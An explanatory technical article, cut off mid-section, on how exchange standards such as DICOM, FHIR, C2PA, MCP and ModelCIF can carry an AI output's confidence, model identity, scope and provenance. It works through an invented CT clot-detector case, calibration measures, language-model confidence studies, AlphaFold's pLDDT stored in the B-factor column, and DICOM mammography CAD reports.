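# Carrying confidence, provenance and intended use with AI outputs through data and interface standards

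## What should travel with an AI output, and how a standard can require it

AI systems often pass their results to software and people that had no part in producing them. For example, a hospital's scan reader writes to the patient record, or an image generator supplies a news site. Metadata, or data about other data, can accompany a result and state which system produced it, the system's confidence in it, and what the maker tested the system for. Whether the metadata reaches the recipient depends largely on exchange standards, which are published specifications of the formats or messages that systems use to exchange data.

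### An invented case

In this invented example, a hospital uses a tool that reads chest CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Version 3.2, which the maker tested only on adults, gives a 16-year-old's scan a score of 0.87. The score is above the hospital's cut-off, so the entry in the patient record is "embolism: yes".

The doctor on the next shift sees only that entry, which would look the same whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99. If the maker withdraws version 3.2 next month because of a fault, nobody can search the records for results that came from it. The record includes the patient's age but not the age range covered by the tests, so the doctor can't use it to check whether the patient falls within that range. A doctor can at least reopen the scan or phone the radiology department, but a program that sorts patients by urgency will act on the "yes" and move this patient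 up the list.

The first missing item was the tool's *confidence*, a machine-readable statement of how likely an output is to be right or how large its error may be. The 0.87 counts as a statement of confidence only if the score behaves like a probability. (The next section covers calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often such outputs prove right.) *Model identity* is the maker, name, version and configuration of the system that produced the output. Configuration is included because a hospital that lowers its cut-off changes what "yes" means, while the version number stays at 3.2.

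*Scope* is the set of uses, inputs and populations for which a system is intended or has been tested. In this example, it is pulmonary embolism on chest CT scans of adults. Scope also affects how to interpret the confidence score, since a score that proved reliable in adults may not be reliable for a 16-year-old. *Provenance* is the record of where an output came from: the model, the inputs, the time, later changes and any human review. It overlaps with model identity, but would add which scan the tool read and whether a radiologist confirmed the finding.

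### Four standards and the systems that use them

Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine, or DICOM (2026), is a standard for moving medical images and related information between imaging equipment and other systems. The DICOM Standards Committee, whose members include medical societies, equipment makers and government agencies, maintains the standard.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging clinical and administrative health data between computer systems, regardless of how each system stores the data (*What Is FHIR?*, US government fact sheet, 2019). The standards organisation Health Level Seven (HL7) maintains it, and the current version is Release 5, according to HL7's *FHIR Specification*.

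The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, maintains the specification for Content Credentials. A Content Credential is a signed record of a media file's origin, linked to the file by cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that stop matching if either the record or the file changes.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) moves messages between applications built on language models and the outside tools and data sources those applications use, according to its specification. The AI company Anthropic open-sourced MCP in November 2024, and it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

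In any of these settings, a *sender* writes the output, an *intermediary* stores or converts it, and a *receiver* uses it. In the CT case, the clot detector is the sender, the hospital's image archive is an intermediary, and the doctor and the sorting program are receivers. HL7's *Obligation Codes* (2026), a list of duties that a FHIR document can place on software, calls these roles producer, exchanger and consumer. The roles depend on what a system does, so one product can change roles in the middle of a job. An exchanger that alters a protected value becomes a consumer and a producer, and takes on the obligations of both. For example, if the interface between the archive and the patient record turned 0.87 into "yes", it also became a sender.

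The sender may also be a different product from the AI. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes rules for combining medical standards, and its *AI Results* allows the "Evidence Creator" to be either the AI software itself or a gateway that encodes results on the software's behalf. A gateway can encode only the facts it receives from the detector, so if the detector's output omits the tested age range, the gateway cannot send it.

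A *profile* is a document that narrows a general standard for one use, often by making optional fields required. *AI Results*, a profile in trial implementation, covers how DICOM objects should store AI findings, such as the coordinates of a blood clot, and what a display must be able to show. HL7 calls a published set of profiles an *implementation guide*. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR*, still a ballot version with no official release, is meant to let users of health data judge the "relevance, validity, applicability, and suitability" of data that an AI has influenced.

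Profiles matter because the base standards are hard to tighten. DICOM permits only changes to an existing class of object that are intended to stay compatible with all editions, and products claim conformance to the class, never to an edition. Adding a compulsory confidence field to an existing class would therefore make older products non-conformant. FHIR is moving the same way, since HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* rules out breaking changes to binding content once Release 6 is complete. A profile can require more without affecting anyone who has not adopted it, provided that it does not contradict the base standard.

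### Why a field may arrive empty

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the capitalised words that MCP and many other internet specifications use to show how strict each requirement is. MUST, or its synonym SHALL, marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an implementer to depart from the rule for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY makes an item optional, so one vendor can include it and another can leave it out.

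Under Bradner's definition, a product without the option must still be ready to work with a product that has it, "though perhaps with reduced functionality". If confidence is a MAY field, the detector can send "embolism: yes" with a confidence of 0.87 to a record system that has no place for the number. The record system keeps only "embolism: yes", yet the exchange counts as a success and both products conform.

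Not all these fields should be MUSTs. Bradner advised using imperatives sparingly, only where interoperation requires them or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. Interoperation does not require a confidence field, because two systems can exchange a bare "yes" without one. The case for making confidence mandatory therefore has to rest on preventing harm, which is much easier to argue for a clot detector than for a photo filter.

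Even a compulsory field can be blank. DICOM sorts its data elements, the individual fields of a file or message, into types:

- A Type 1 element must be present and hold a valid value. An empty one is a protocol violation under DICOM's *Data Element Type* (2024).
- A Type 2 element must be present, but DICOM's *Type 2 Required Data Elements* (2026) permits a length of zero if the sender does not have the value or has a specific reason for withholding it.
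- A Type 3 element is optional. Its absence "does not convey any significance", in the words of DICOM's *Type 3 Optional Data Elements* (2024), and an empty one means exactly the same as a missing one.

If a profile made scope a Type 2 element, the detector could send it blank without breaking any rule. A careful receiver could still treat the missing scope as a reason for caution. A Type 1 element must have a valid value, but "valid" here means the right kind of data in the right quantity. A free-text entry reading "not specified" would pass unless the field's definition restricted its values.

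FHIR starts with cardinality, the minimum and maximum number of times an element can appear. HL7's *Conformance Rules* lists it as one of the three properties that place requirements on software. HL7's newer obligation codes add finer grades of requirement, but a conforming system can still leave out a value. Under "populate if known", a system conforms even if it can never know the value. Plain "populate" is stricter because the system must be able to supply a value, but it may still omit the element when no data exists or when a rule forbids sharing it. Privacy rules could plausibly keep provenance out in this way, for instance where the record names the radiologist who reviewed the scan.

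### Writing, preserving, displaying and acting

The rules so far concern what the sender puts in the message, which is one of four duties. The obligation codes are useful because they separate this duty from the other three. HL7's *Obligation Extension* (2026), which attaches these codes to a field, defines obligations as rules about "application behaviour, not the content of the element itself", and lets a guide assign each duty to a particular kind of system. The table applies the four duties to one fact from the CT case, that the maker tested version 3.2 only on adults.

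| Duty | HL7's code | What it would mean in the CT case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | populate | The detector includes "tested on adults" when it has that value and may share it | The field can be missing from a given result |
| Preserve | persist, no-alter | The archive stores the value and passes it on unchanged | How long the archive keeps it |
| Display | display | The workstation shows the value when it shows the result | Where and how the value appears |
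| Act | process, handle | The sorting program compares the value with the patient's age and asks for human review | The implementation guide has to spell out the processing |

Each duty can fail while the others hold. The detector may write the scope correctly, but the archive may then lose it. Such loss during copying, conversion or upload is called stripping, and has its own section. If the scope survives, the workstation may have no space to display it. Or the doctor may be able to read it, but the sorting program never checks the field and moves the patient up the list anyway. DICOM's element types can't prevent the last two failures, because they govern only what a data set contains. *AI Results* sets display requirements as well as storage requirements.

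The code for "handle" is the closest in the list to a general duty to act. HL7 concedes that the rule is vague about what a receiver should do, but software that ignores the element does not conform. In HL7's example, a record has the status "entered in error". One program might discard the record and another might warn the user, but no program may carry on as though the status were absent. HL7 notes that the code typically marks elements that are known to put patients at risk if software ignores them. The code therefore seems suitable for a scope of use that excludes the patient.

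A weaker code for receivers, "no-error", requires software to accept a valid value without rejecting the data, though the receiver may then ignore the value. Without the code, a receiver may refuse a whole record merely because the element is present. If a sender adds an unfamiliar confidence field, its clot finding could therefore fail to arrive.

Intermediaries sometimes have good reason to edit the information they are meant to preserve. For example, an archive may replace a patient number with the local hospital's version, which DICOM treats as a minor change to the same object. Under DICOM, an edit that changes the content's meaning creates a new object with a new identifier. Removing the age limit from a result would seem to change its meaning, but a programmer clearing out unused fields might disagree.

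### How anyone checks, and whom a standard binds

Conformance means that a product meets the requirements of a specification. The ways of checking it differ a great deal between the four standards.

DICOM requires every maker to publish a Conformance Statement, which lists the optional parts of the standard that the product supports. According to DICOM's *Purpose of a Conformance Statement* (2026), a knowledgeable user should be able to compare the statements of two products and work out how far they can communicate. A hospital could in principle learn this way, before buying, that its archive does not support a field that the clot detector writes. This check depends on the statements being accurate, but the part of the standard on conformance, DICOM (2026), contains no procedure for testing whether a product conforms to the standard or matches its own statement.

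C2PA reviews applicants through a conformance programme that opened in June 2025. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that makers of software that creates or reads Content Credentials sign a legal agreement and submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and that accepted products go on a public list. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* likened the programme to the certification of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices, but the early programme may have been less strict than that comparison suggests. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, participants in the first phase would assert their own compliance because auditing was complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly.

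MCP comes closest to what an engineer would call a test. Its maintainers publish a test suite, and results are public for the official software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP products. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a 100% pass rate for the top tier and 80% for the second, with no minimum for the third. Only required tests count, and no tier requires support for extensions to the protocol, so a confidence field in an extension would not affect a kit's tier. The tiers also grade the kits rather than the products people use. Carleton (2026), a maintainer of the protocol at Anthropic, announced hosted tests for deployed products in September 2026 and noted that the July revision was the first to make conformance tests part of the process for changing the specification.

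Any such test checks behaviour only under chosen conditions. For example, a product typically satisfies HL7's code "able to populate" by showing during testing that it fills the field correctly under some conditions. The clot detector could pass by filling in its scope for a test scan of an adult, then leave the field empty for the 16-year-old without breaching that code.

A standard also does not bind anyone who has not adopted it. A maker whose detector sends results in a private format breaks no rule of DICOM or FHIR. The US National Electrical Manufacturers Association, which publishes DICOM, states in the standard that it "has no power" to police or enforce compliance. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, according to its specification. HL7's guide on AI transparency provides a way to report facts about AI use but leaves others to decide who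 must report them.

A voluntary rule can still affect many products if it is widely adopted. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion downloads a month of its top-tier kits. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but a requirement built into those kits would reach many products whose makers had never considered confidence fields. The hospital in the CT case can act more directly by naming a profile in its purchase contract and making conformance a condition of sale.

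## Deciding what the confidence, identity and scope fields should say

When a hospital's purchase contract requires a confidence field, the contract or profile also has to specify whether the number is a probability or an internal score. If the internal score falls between 0 and 1, the two look identical in a message.

### Five forms of confidence

| Form | Example from the CT case | What a receiver can do with it | What it needs alongside |
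|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.87 | Rank scans read by the same version | The version, and whether high means good |
| Calibrated probability | 87% chance of a clot | Weigh a missed clot against a false alarm | The event, the test population and the date of the test |
| Interval | Clot 6 mm wide, 95% interval 4 to 8 mm | Check whether a treatment threshold falls inside it | The unit, and how often such intervals contain the true value |
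| Set of possible answers | "Embolism" or "motion artefact" | Act on a set of one and send longer sets to a person | How often such sets contain the right answer |
| Verbal grade | "High confidence" | Show it to a reader | The numerical range behind each word |

A raw score is good enough for sorting a worklist, but the hospital can't use it to work out where to set a cut-off, because 0.87 might correspond to any rate of correct answers. It can use a calibrated probability instead. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that among the predictions a system makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Suppose the hospital considers a missed clot 20 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent review. If p is the calibrated probability of a clot, an urgent review is worthwhile whenever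 20 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 5%.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions two ways a maker can add calibration after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a single number, which the maker picks so that the resulting probabilities match the results on held-out cases. A conformal procedure uses held-out cases to produce sets or intervals just large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. That rate is an average over cases like the held-out ones, so a hospital with different patients may not get it.

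The event that the probability refers to needs to be defined carefully. The 0.87 could be the probability that there is a clot anywhere in the scan, that the marked spot is a clot, or that a radiologist would agree with the finding. Negative results are even easier to misread. If the detector gives a 3% chance of a clot and reports "embolism: no", its confidence in that output is 97%, which a receiver could mistake for a 97% chance of a clot.

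Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group outputs into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. If half the outputs are in a bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% are correct, and the other half are in a bin with an average confidence of 0.6 and 60% are correct, the ECE is 0.05.

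A detector can have a low ECE and still be useless. In a hospital where 10% of scanned patients have a clot, a detector that gives every scan a 10% chance has an ECE of zero but can't tell which patients have clots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore also describe the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't change if a maker inflates every score by the same amount. A profile that calls for evidence of calibration should probably call for the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE.

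### Why a correct number can mislead at another hospital

Suppose that a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of patients who have a clot, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of those who don't. The chance that a flagged patient really has a clot is:

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a hospital where 10% of scanned patients have a clot, 1,000 scans include 100 patients with clots, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without clots, so half of the positive results are correct. At a hospital where 1% of scanned patients have a clot, the same software, over 1,000 scans, flags 9 of the 10 patients with clots and 99 of the 990 without. Only 9 of those 108 positive results, or about 8%, are correct.

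The same thing happens to a calibrated probability. Suppose the 0.87 is correct at the first hospital. The odds of a clot there were 1 to 9 before the scan. A probability of 0.87 equals odds of about 6.7 to 1, so the scan raised the odds about 60-fold. At the second hospital the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same 60-fold increase brings the probability to only 38%.

A receiver needs the first hospital's prevalence, 10%, to make this correction. "Tested on adults at three hospitals" isn't enough, so the description of the test population should include the prevalence as a number. The correction also assumes that clots look alike in both places, which may be false if one hospital sees mostly severe cases. The date of the test matters because the patients and the scanners may have changed since.

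### How well language models state their confidence

The confidence field is harder to define for language models because they have more than one possible confidence signal. One is the probability a model assigns to each token, a word or part of a word, as it generates text. Another is stated confidence, which the model writes in its output when prompted to say how sure it is.

Many products can't get token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed which commercial models return them, for models released up to March 2026:

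- OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each step. Its o1 and GPT-5 return none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return up to five in some configurations.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returns up to 20, but Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro return none.
- Anthropic's Claude models have never returned any.

Whether a model's token probabilities are available can also depend on the route used to reach it. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemini's interface gave no token probabilities, while Google's Vertex AI cloud service did. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives the documented range for Gemini and Vertex AI as up to 20 alternatives, so Hsiao's "no" may not hold for every route. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway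 to more than 500 models. They got token probabilities from 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) that responded.

A standard that required token probabilities would therefore shut out many products. Any language model can state its confidence, since it only has to write a number, but the number is often too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the cleaner version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across models from six labs, a program that accepted every answer with a stated confidence above 80 would have let through 120 of the 167 wrong answers in the buried version.

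Some models do better on other tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, so newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated.

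A model's calibration depends heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench*. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, it got 34% right and had a calibration error of 46 percentage points. The most accurate model on that leaderboard got 55% right with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up got 46.5% right with an error of 20. A calibration figure from one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about another kind, and a hospital that wants calibrated summaries of discharge letters needs a test on discharge letters.

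A hospital might prefer a smaller model because it can run it on its own computers, but smaller models may be unable to supply a useful confidence score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

The prompt also affects confidence scores, including those based on token probabilities. Hsiao had ten models judge whether a source supported a piece of text. Adding a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past reduced the calibration error of all ten, and GPT-5.4's fell from 12.7% to 7.1%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets and measured how the probability of each answer changed with the text before it. The average was 0.149 after the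 question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

Whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal remains unsettled. Hsiao found that stated confidence was the better signal on subjective judging tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which reversed the usual advice. But in Kim and Kang's experiments, changing only where they read the token probability changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A standard probably shouldn't choose between them, but it could require the sender to name the signal and identify the prompt, since the number can't be interpreted without them.

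Product makers will mostly have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. They also point out that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, but that the training that turns them into assistants worsens calibration even as accuracy improves.

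### Naming the model

A version string identifies a model well when a hospital installs the software itself, because the software stays the same until someone installs a new version. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider could change the model without changing the version string.

Chauvin and colleagues tested how stable such labels are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints at ten providers and compared the probabilities of the reply's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software, so some changes may have made little difference to answers. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said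 it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The same model name can therefore mean different things at two hosts, or at one host in June and September. An identity field for a hosted model should include the host and the time of the request as well as the maker, name and version, so that the hospital can search for results from one host after a certain date. For a model it runs on its own computers, the hospital could record a cryptographic hash of the model file instead.

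A hosted model's configuration can also change unexpectedly. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) reached users of xAI's Grok on X.

The identity field is harder to fill in when several models work in sequence. Suppose the clot detector passes its finding to a language model, which writes a summary for the patient record and states 98% confidence that the summary matches the finding. If the record keeps only the last model's name and number, a doctor could easily take 98% for the chance of a clot. The relevant number is the detector's 87%, which the record omits. Errors also build up along a sequence. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. The message needs an ordered list of steps, each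 with its model identity, its confidence and the event that the confidence refers to.

### Scope that a program can check

Scope often appears in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. A radiologist can read the card before the hospital buys the product. The program that sorts patients by urgency can't do much with a phrase such as "validated in an adult population", but it could use conditions like these:

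- scan type: CT
- body region: chest
- patient age: 18 or over

The program compares each condition with the data it already has. The 16-year-old fails the third condition, so the result goes to a person. The program needs a third outcome besides "met" and "not met", because some records will have no age. If it counts a missing age as a pass, the check won't work for the most poorly kept records.

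Each condition should also indicate whether it describes what the maker tested or what the maker intends. "Tested only on adults" means that the detector's performance on teenagers is unknown, so human review seems reasonable. "Not for use under 18" may mean that the maker has seen the detector fail, in which case the program should probably withhold the result. The number of patients in each age band is worth sending too, because a tested range of 18 to 90 would cover a 19-year-old even if the test had included only two people under 25.

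Some parts of scope can't become conditions. If a card says that the detector supports a radiologist's reading and does not replace it, compliance depends on what the hospital does with the result, and nothing in the scan can show that. The message therefore needs a reference to the model card as well as the conditions, and the reference should identify the edition of the card that applied when the detector read the scan. (FHIR has its own way of encoding model cards, which the section on health records covers.)

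### AlphaFold and the wrong column

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, attaches a confidence score to every part of every prediction, but the score's location in the file caused years of trouble.

For each residue, or unit in a protein's chain, AlphaFold gives a pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), a score from 0 to 100 for how well the predicted structure around that residue is likely to match the real one. A higher score means a better expected match. AlphaFold's files put this score in the column that the PDB format, the older standard file format for protein structures, used for the B-factor. The B-factor measures how spread out an atom's position is, so a higher value means the position is less certain.

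Viewing software could display the new score straight away, and according to Proteopedia, FirstGlance in Jmol and iCn3D automatically reverse their usual colour scheme for predicted structures. The score caused problems in programs that use B-factors in calculations. In molecular replacement, crystallographers use a predicted structure as a starting point for working out the real one from X-ray data, and atoms with high B-factors get less weight. *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE* (2022) warned that without conversion, the residues with the highest confidence would get the lowest weight.

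The tool that the paper describes first estimates the error in position, in ångströms, as Δ = 1.5 × e^(4 × (0.7 − p)), where p is the pLDDT on a scale of 0 to 1. It then calculates the B-factor as 8π²Δ²/3. A residue with a pLDDT of 90 has an estimated error of about 0.7 Å and a B-factor of about 12, while one with a pLDDT of 50 has an estimated error of about 3.3 Å and a B-factor of about 293. If a crystallographer skips the conversion, the program reads the B-factors as 90 and 50 and treats the lower-confidence residue as more reliable.

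The column is ambiguous even for software that expects a prediction. It may contain a real B-factor, a pLDDT or, in files from the predictor RoseTTAFold, an estimated error in position. Herráez notes in *Color protein residues by pLDDT score* that the scale of pLDDT in this column also varies, from 0 to 1 in ESMFold files and from 0 to 100 in AlphaFold files. Unless the user specifies the scale, the conversion tool has to infer it from the range of values in the file.

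People kept making the mistake despite the warning and the tool. In January 2026 the crystallographer Randy Read told a mailing list for users of crystallography software that "we keep seeing people making this mistake" (Read (2026), in *pruning & confidence of AlphaFold models for MR*). Another member suggested adding a confidence field to mmCIF, the format that succeeded PDB. Read replied that AlphaFold's mmCIF files already had a properly named list of pLDDT values, one for each residue, but the atom records in the same files still labelled the pLDDT as a B-factor. Software has reason to keep using the old label because the widely used viewer UCSF ChimeraX takes the pLDDT from the B-factor field in both PDB and mmCIF files (*ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*).

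Reusing an existing field for confidence is in one respect worse than adding a new one, because it can cause errors that go unnoticed. If a pLDDT is stored in the B-factor field, an old program will use it in calculations as a B-factor and give no error. The program would usually ignore a new field, so only the confidence would be lost.

A suitable format existed before AlphaFold2 came out in 2021. ModelCIF, an extension of mmCIF for computed structures, dates from 2018 and defines fields for model quality, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*, an account of the main US archive of protein structures. In a ModelCIF file, each score has a name, a type, a level (such as the whole structure, one residue or a pair of residues) and a link to the software that produced it. An entry can also explain how to read the score. For AlphaFold 3's overall ranking score, code from ModelArchive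 (2026), a public archive of computed structures, writes that the range is −100 to 1.5 and that higher is better.

The level at which confidence is reported matters because one score per residue leaves out a good deal. AlphaFold may predict the shape of each half of a protein with high confidence but their relative position with low confidence. It reports the uncertainty about position in a separate table, the predicted aligned error, which has a value for every pair of residues and so cannot fit in the B-factor column. *ModelCIF Update* (Tauriello, Lill and colleagues, 2026) extends the ModelCIF format with scores for individual atoms and for pairs that involve them, along with experimental evidence for or against a predicted complex. Protein designers often use one model to generate a backbone, another to choose the amino acids and a third to check the result. A ModelCIF file can list these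 steps in order, with the software, version, inputs and outputs of each.

Better fields do not widen what the score covers. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the AlphaFold database, gives the example of the human protein 4E-BP2. AlphaFold2 predicts a helical structure for it with high confidence, but in nature the protein takes that shape only when bound to a partner. The bound structure was in AlphaFold2's training data. A receiver that looked only at the pLDDT could not tell that the structure depends on binding, because that condition concerns scope. The pLDDT also does not show how flexible a protein is, which is part of what a B-factor reflects. *pLDDT Values in AlphaFold2 Protein Models* (Carugo, 2023) reports that the score is unrelated to local flexibility in globular (compact, rounded) proteins.

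The database also labels scores of 70 to 90 "high confidence" and scores of 50 to 70 "low confidence", so residues at 69 and 71 get opposite labels although their estimated errors are almost the same. A program that received only the labels couldn't tell how close the two scores were.

Adopting the right format doesn't guarantee correct contents either. AlphaFold 3 writes ModelCIF files, but they depart from the format's definitions in several places, and ModelArchive runs a script to repair them. One repair concerns identity, because AlphaFold 3 ranks the structures it predicts for a protein but names every one "Top ranked model".

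## Encoding the fields in medical imaging results

AlphaFold's confidence scores caused errors because they were stored in a column that already had another meaning. DICOM's structured reports avoid this by giving every value a code that identifies what it is. If a report includes an 87% certainty and a 6 mm width, software can tell them apart by their codes and units, as long as the sender chose the right ones.

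### How a structured report works

A structured report is a DICOM object made of coded statements rather than pixels. Each statement pairs a concept with a value. In the statement (121071, DCM, "Finding") = (59282003, SCT, "Pulmonary embolism"), the concept comes from DICOM's dictionary and the value from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of medical terms. Software uses the numbers rather than the quoted words, which are there for people. A value can also be text, a date, a number with a unit, a set of coordinates or a reference to an image.

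The statements form a tree, and each link in the tree has a type. For example, "mass" might *have the property* "91% certain" and be *inferred from* two dense areas, whose outlines the software *selected from* two X-ray images. A program can follow these links from a conclusion down to the images behind it. (X-ray machines use the same structure to report radiation doses.)

A template lists the statements that a kind of report can contain. It marks each one as mandatory (M) or optional for the sender (U), sometimes with a condition (MC or UC). An optional statement works like a MAY field.

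### The mammography template of 2001

DICOM has had fields for an algorithm's identity and confidence since Supplement 50, *Mammography Computer-Aided Detection SR SOP Class*, whose final text is dated 18 May 2001. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible cancers on mammograms (breast X-rays). The format was meant for programs as well as people, since a CAD system could read the previous year's report and look for changes.

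The supplement included some items that CAD systems of the time could not yet produce, because the committee expected them to become relevant. Makers could fill in the optional items "as they see fit". The committee acknowledged that this would make more work for receivers, whose software might have to handle many different, sparsely filled trees.

The template for a finding on a single image, in its current form in DICOM's *TID 4006 Mammography CAD Single Image Finding* (2026), includes these items:

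| Item | Requirement | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering intent | Mandatory | Whether a display must show the finding, may show it or should keep it hidden |
| Algorithm identification | Mandatory | Which algorithm made the finding |
| Certainty of finding | Optional | How likely the finding is to be of the stated type, from 0 to 100% |
| Probability of cancer | Optional, and not allowed for items such as image quality | A percentage from 0 to 100 |

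The choice of mandatory items roughly fits Bradner's advice to require only what is needed for interoperation or safety. A display needs the rendering intent to distinguish findings meant for the radiologist from intermediate steps in the software's analysis, but it can show a mark without a certainty value.

Separate items for certainty and probability of cancer also address the previous section's problem that a bare percentage doesn't identify the event it refers to. Software can report 91% certainty that a shadow is a mass and a different probability that the mass is cancer. But the template has no row for evidence of calibration or a description of the patients in the maker's tests.

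### The standard's own example

DICOM's *Calcification and Mass Detection, Temporal Differencing With Findings* (2026) gives a full example of a report. A patient returns for another mammogram after a year, and a mass in her left breast has grown from 1 to 4 cm². This is the part of the tree that concerns the mass, in shortened form:

```
Impression: increase in size
  Description: "Worrisome increase in size"
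  Recommended follow-up: needle localization and biopsy
  Certainty of impression: 84%
  Algorithm: Lesion Analyzer V1.0
  Mass, compared across the two years
    Certainty of feature: 91%
    Probability of cancer: 84%
    Difference in size: 3 cm2
    Algorithm: Temporal Change V0.1
    Mass in this year's images
      Algorithm: Mass Maker V1.9
      Density in each of two views
        Algorithm: Density Detector V3.7
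    Mass in last year's images
      (same two algorithms)
```

The tree gives the name and version of each of the four algorithms that contributed to the impression. If the maker found a fault in Density Detector V3.7, a program could find this report and identify which conclusions depended on that algorithm. The previous section argued that results from several models in sequence need such a list, and the mammography format has had one for 25 years.

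The certainty values are less complete. There are none for the findings of Mass Maker or Density Detector, or for the report's overall assessment, "suspicious abnormality, biopsy should be considered". A receiver therefore has certainty values for later steps of the analysis but not for the shadows the software first detected.

It's also unclear what the 84% certainty of impression means. DICOM's *TID 4002 Mammography CAD Impression/Recommendation Body* (2019), which makes the item optional, defines it as the certainty that the device places on the impression, from 0 (no certainty) to 100 (certainty). A probability of 0 would instead mean that the impression was definitely wrong. The definition also doesn't specify what would make an impression correct, and "worrisome" is a matter of judgement, so a hospital would struggle to check the number's calibration. Certainty of finding is easier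 to test, because a radiologist can decide whether a marked spot is a mass.

The example's second lesion, a cluster of calcifications that has grown from two to six, shows why the codes matter. The software reports a 100% certainty of impression, a 99% certainty of feature and a 54% probability of cancer. A program that copied the first percentage it found into a field called "confidence" would attach 100% to a lesion that is about as likely as not to be cancer.

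The report also lists which algorithms ran, on which images, and whether they succeeded, so a doctor can tell a scan where the software found nothing from one it failed to process.

This template covers only mammograms. A related format for chest X-rays "saw no uptake", according to IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), and IHE retired its profile for displaying those results in June 2024. Most newer AI products need something more general, which *AI Results* is meant to provide.

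### What AI Results requires

The *AI Results* profile has been in trial implementation since at least July 2020, the date of IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2020). The requirements described here come from revision 1.2, dated July 2022. IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* lists a later revision, dated 8 August 2025, and still classes the profile as in trial implementation.

The profile builds every result from a small set of parts, such as findings, measurements, locations and outlined regions. A display must support all of these parts, so it can show results from an algorithm that the display's maker does not know about. A sender needs to support only the parts it uses.

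**Model identity.** The sender "shall describe each algorithm" that it used to generate the result. The description goes in the object's header and must include the manufacturer, the model name, the software version and a device identifier, which IHE compares to a serial number. This location is the same for reports and image-like results, so displays can read the description from one place. The header can describe several algorithms. IHE considers a new device identifier appropriate whenever the algorithm changes, but the clause doesn't mention configuration, such as the hospital's cut-off.

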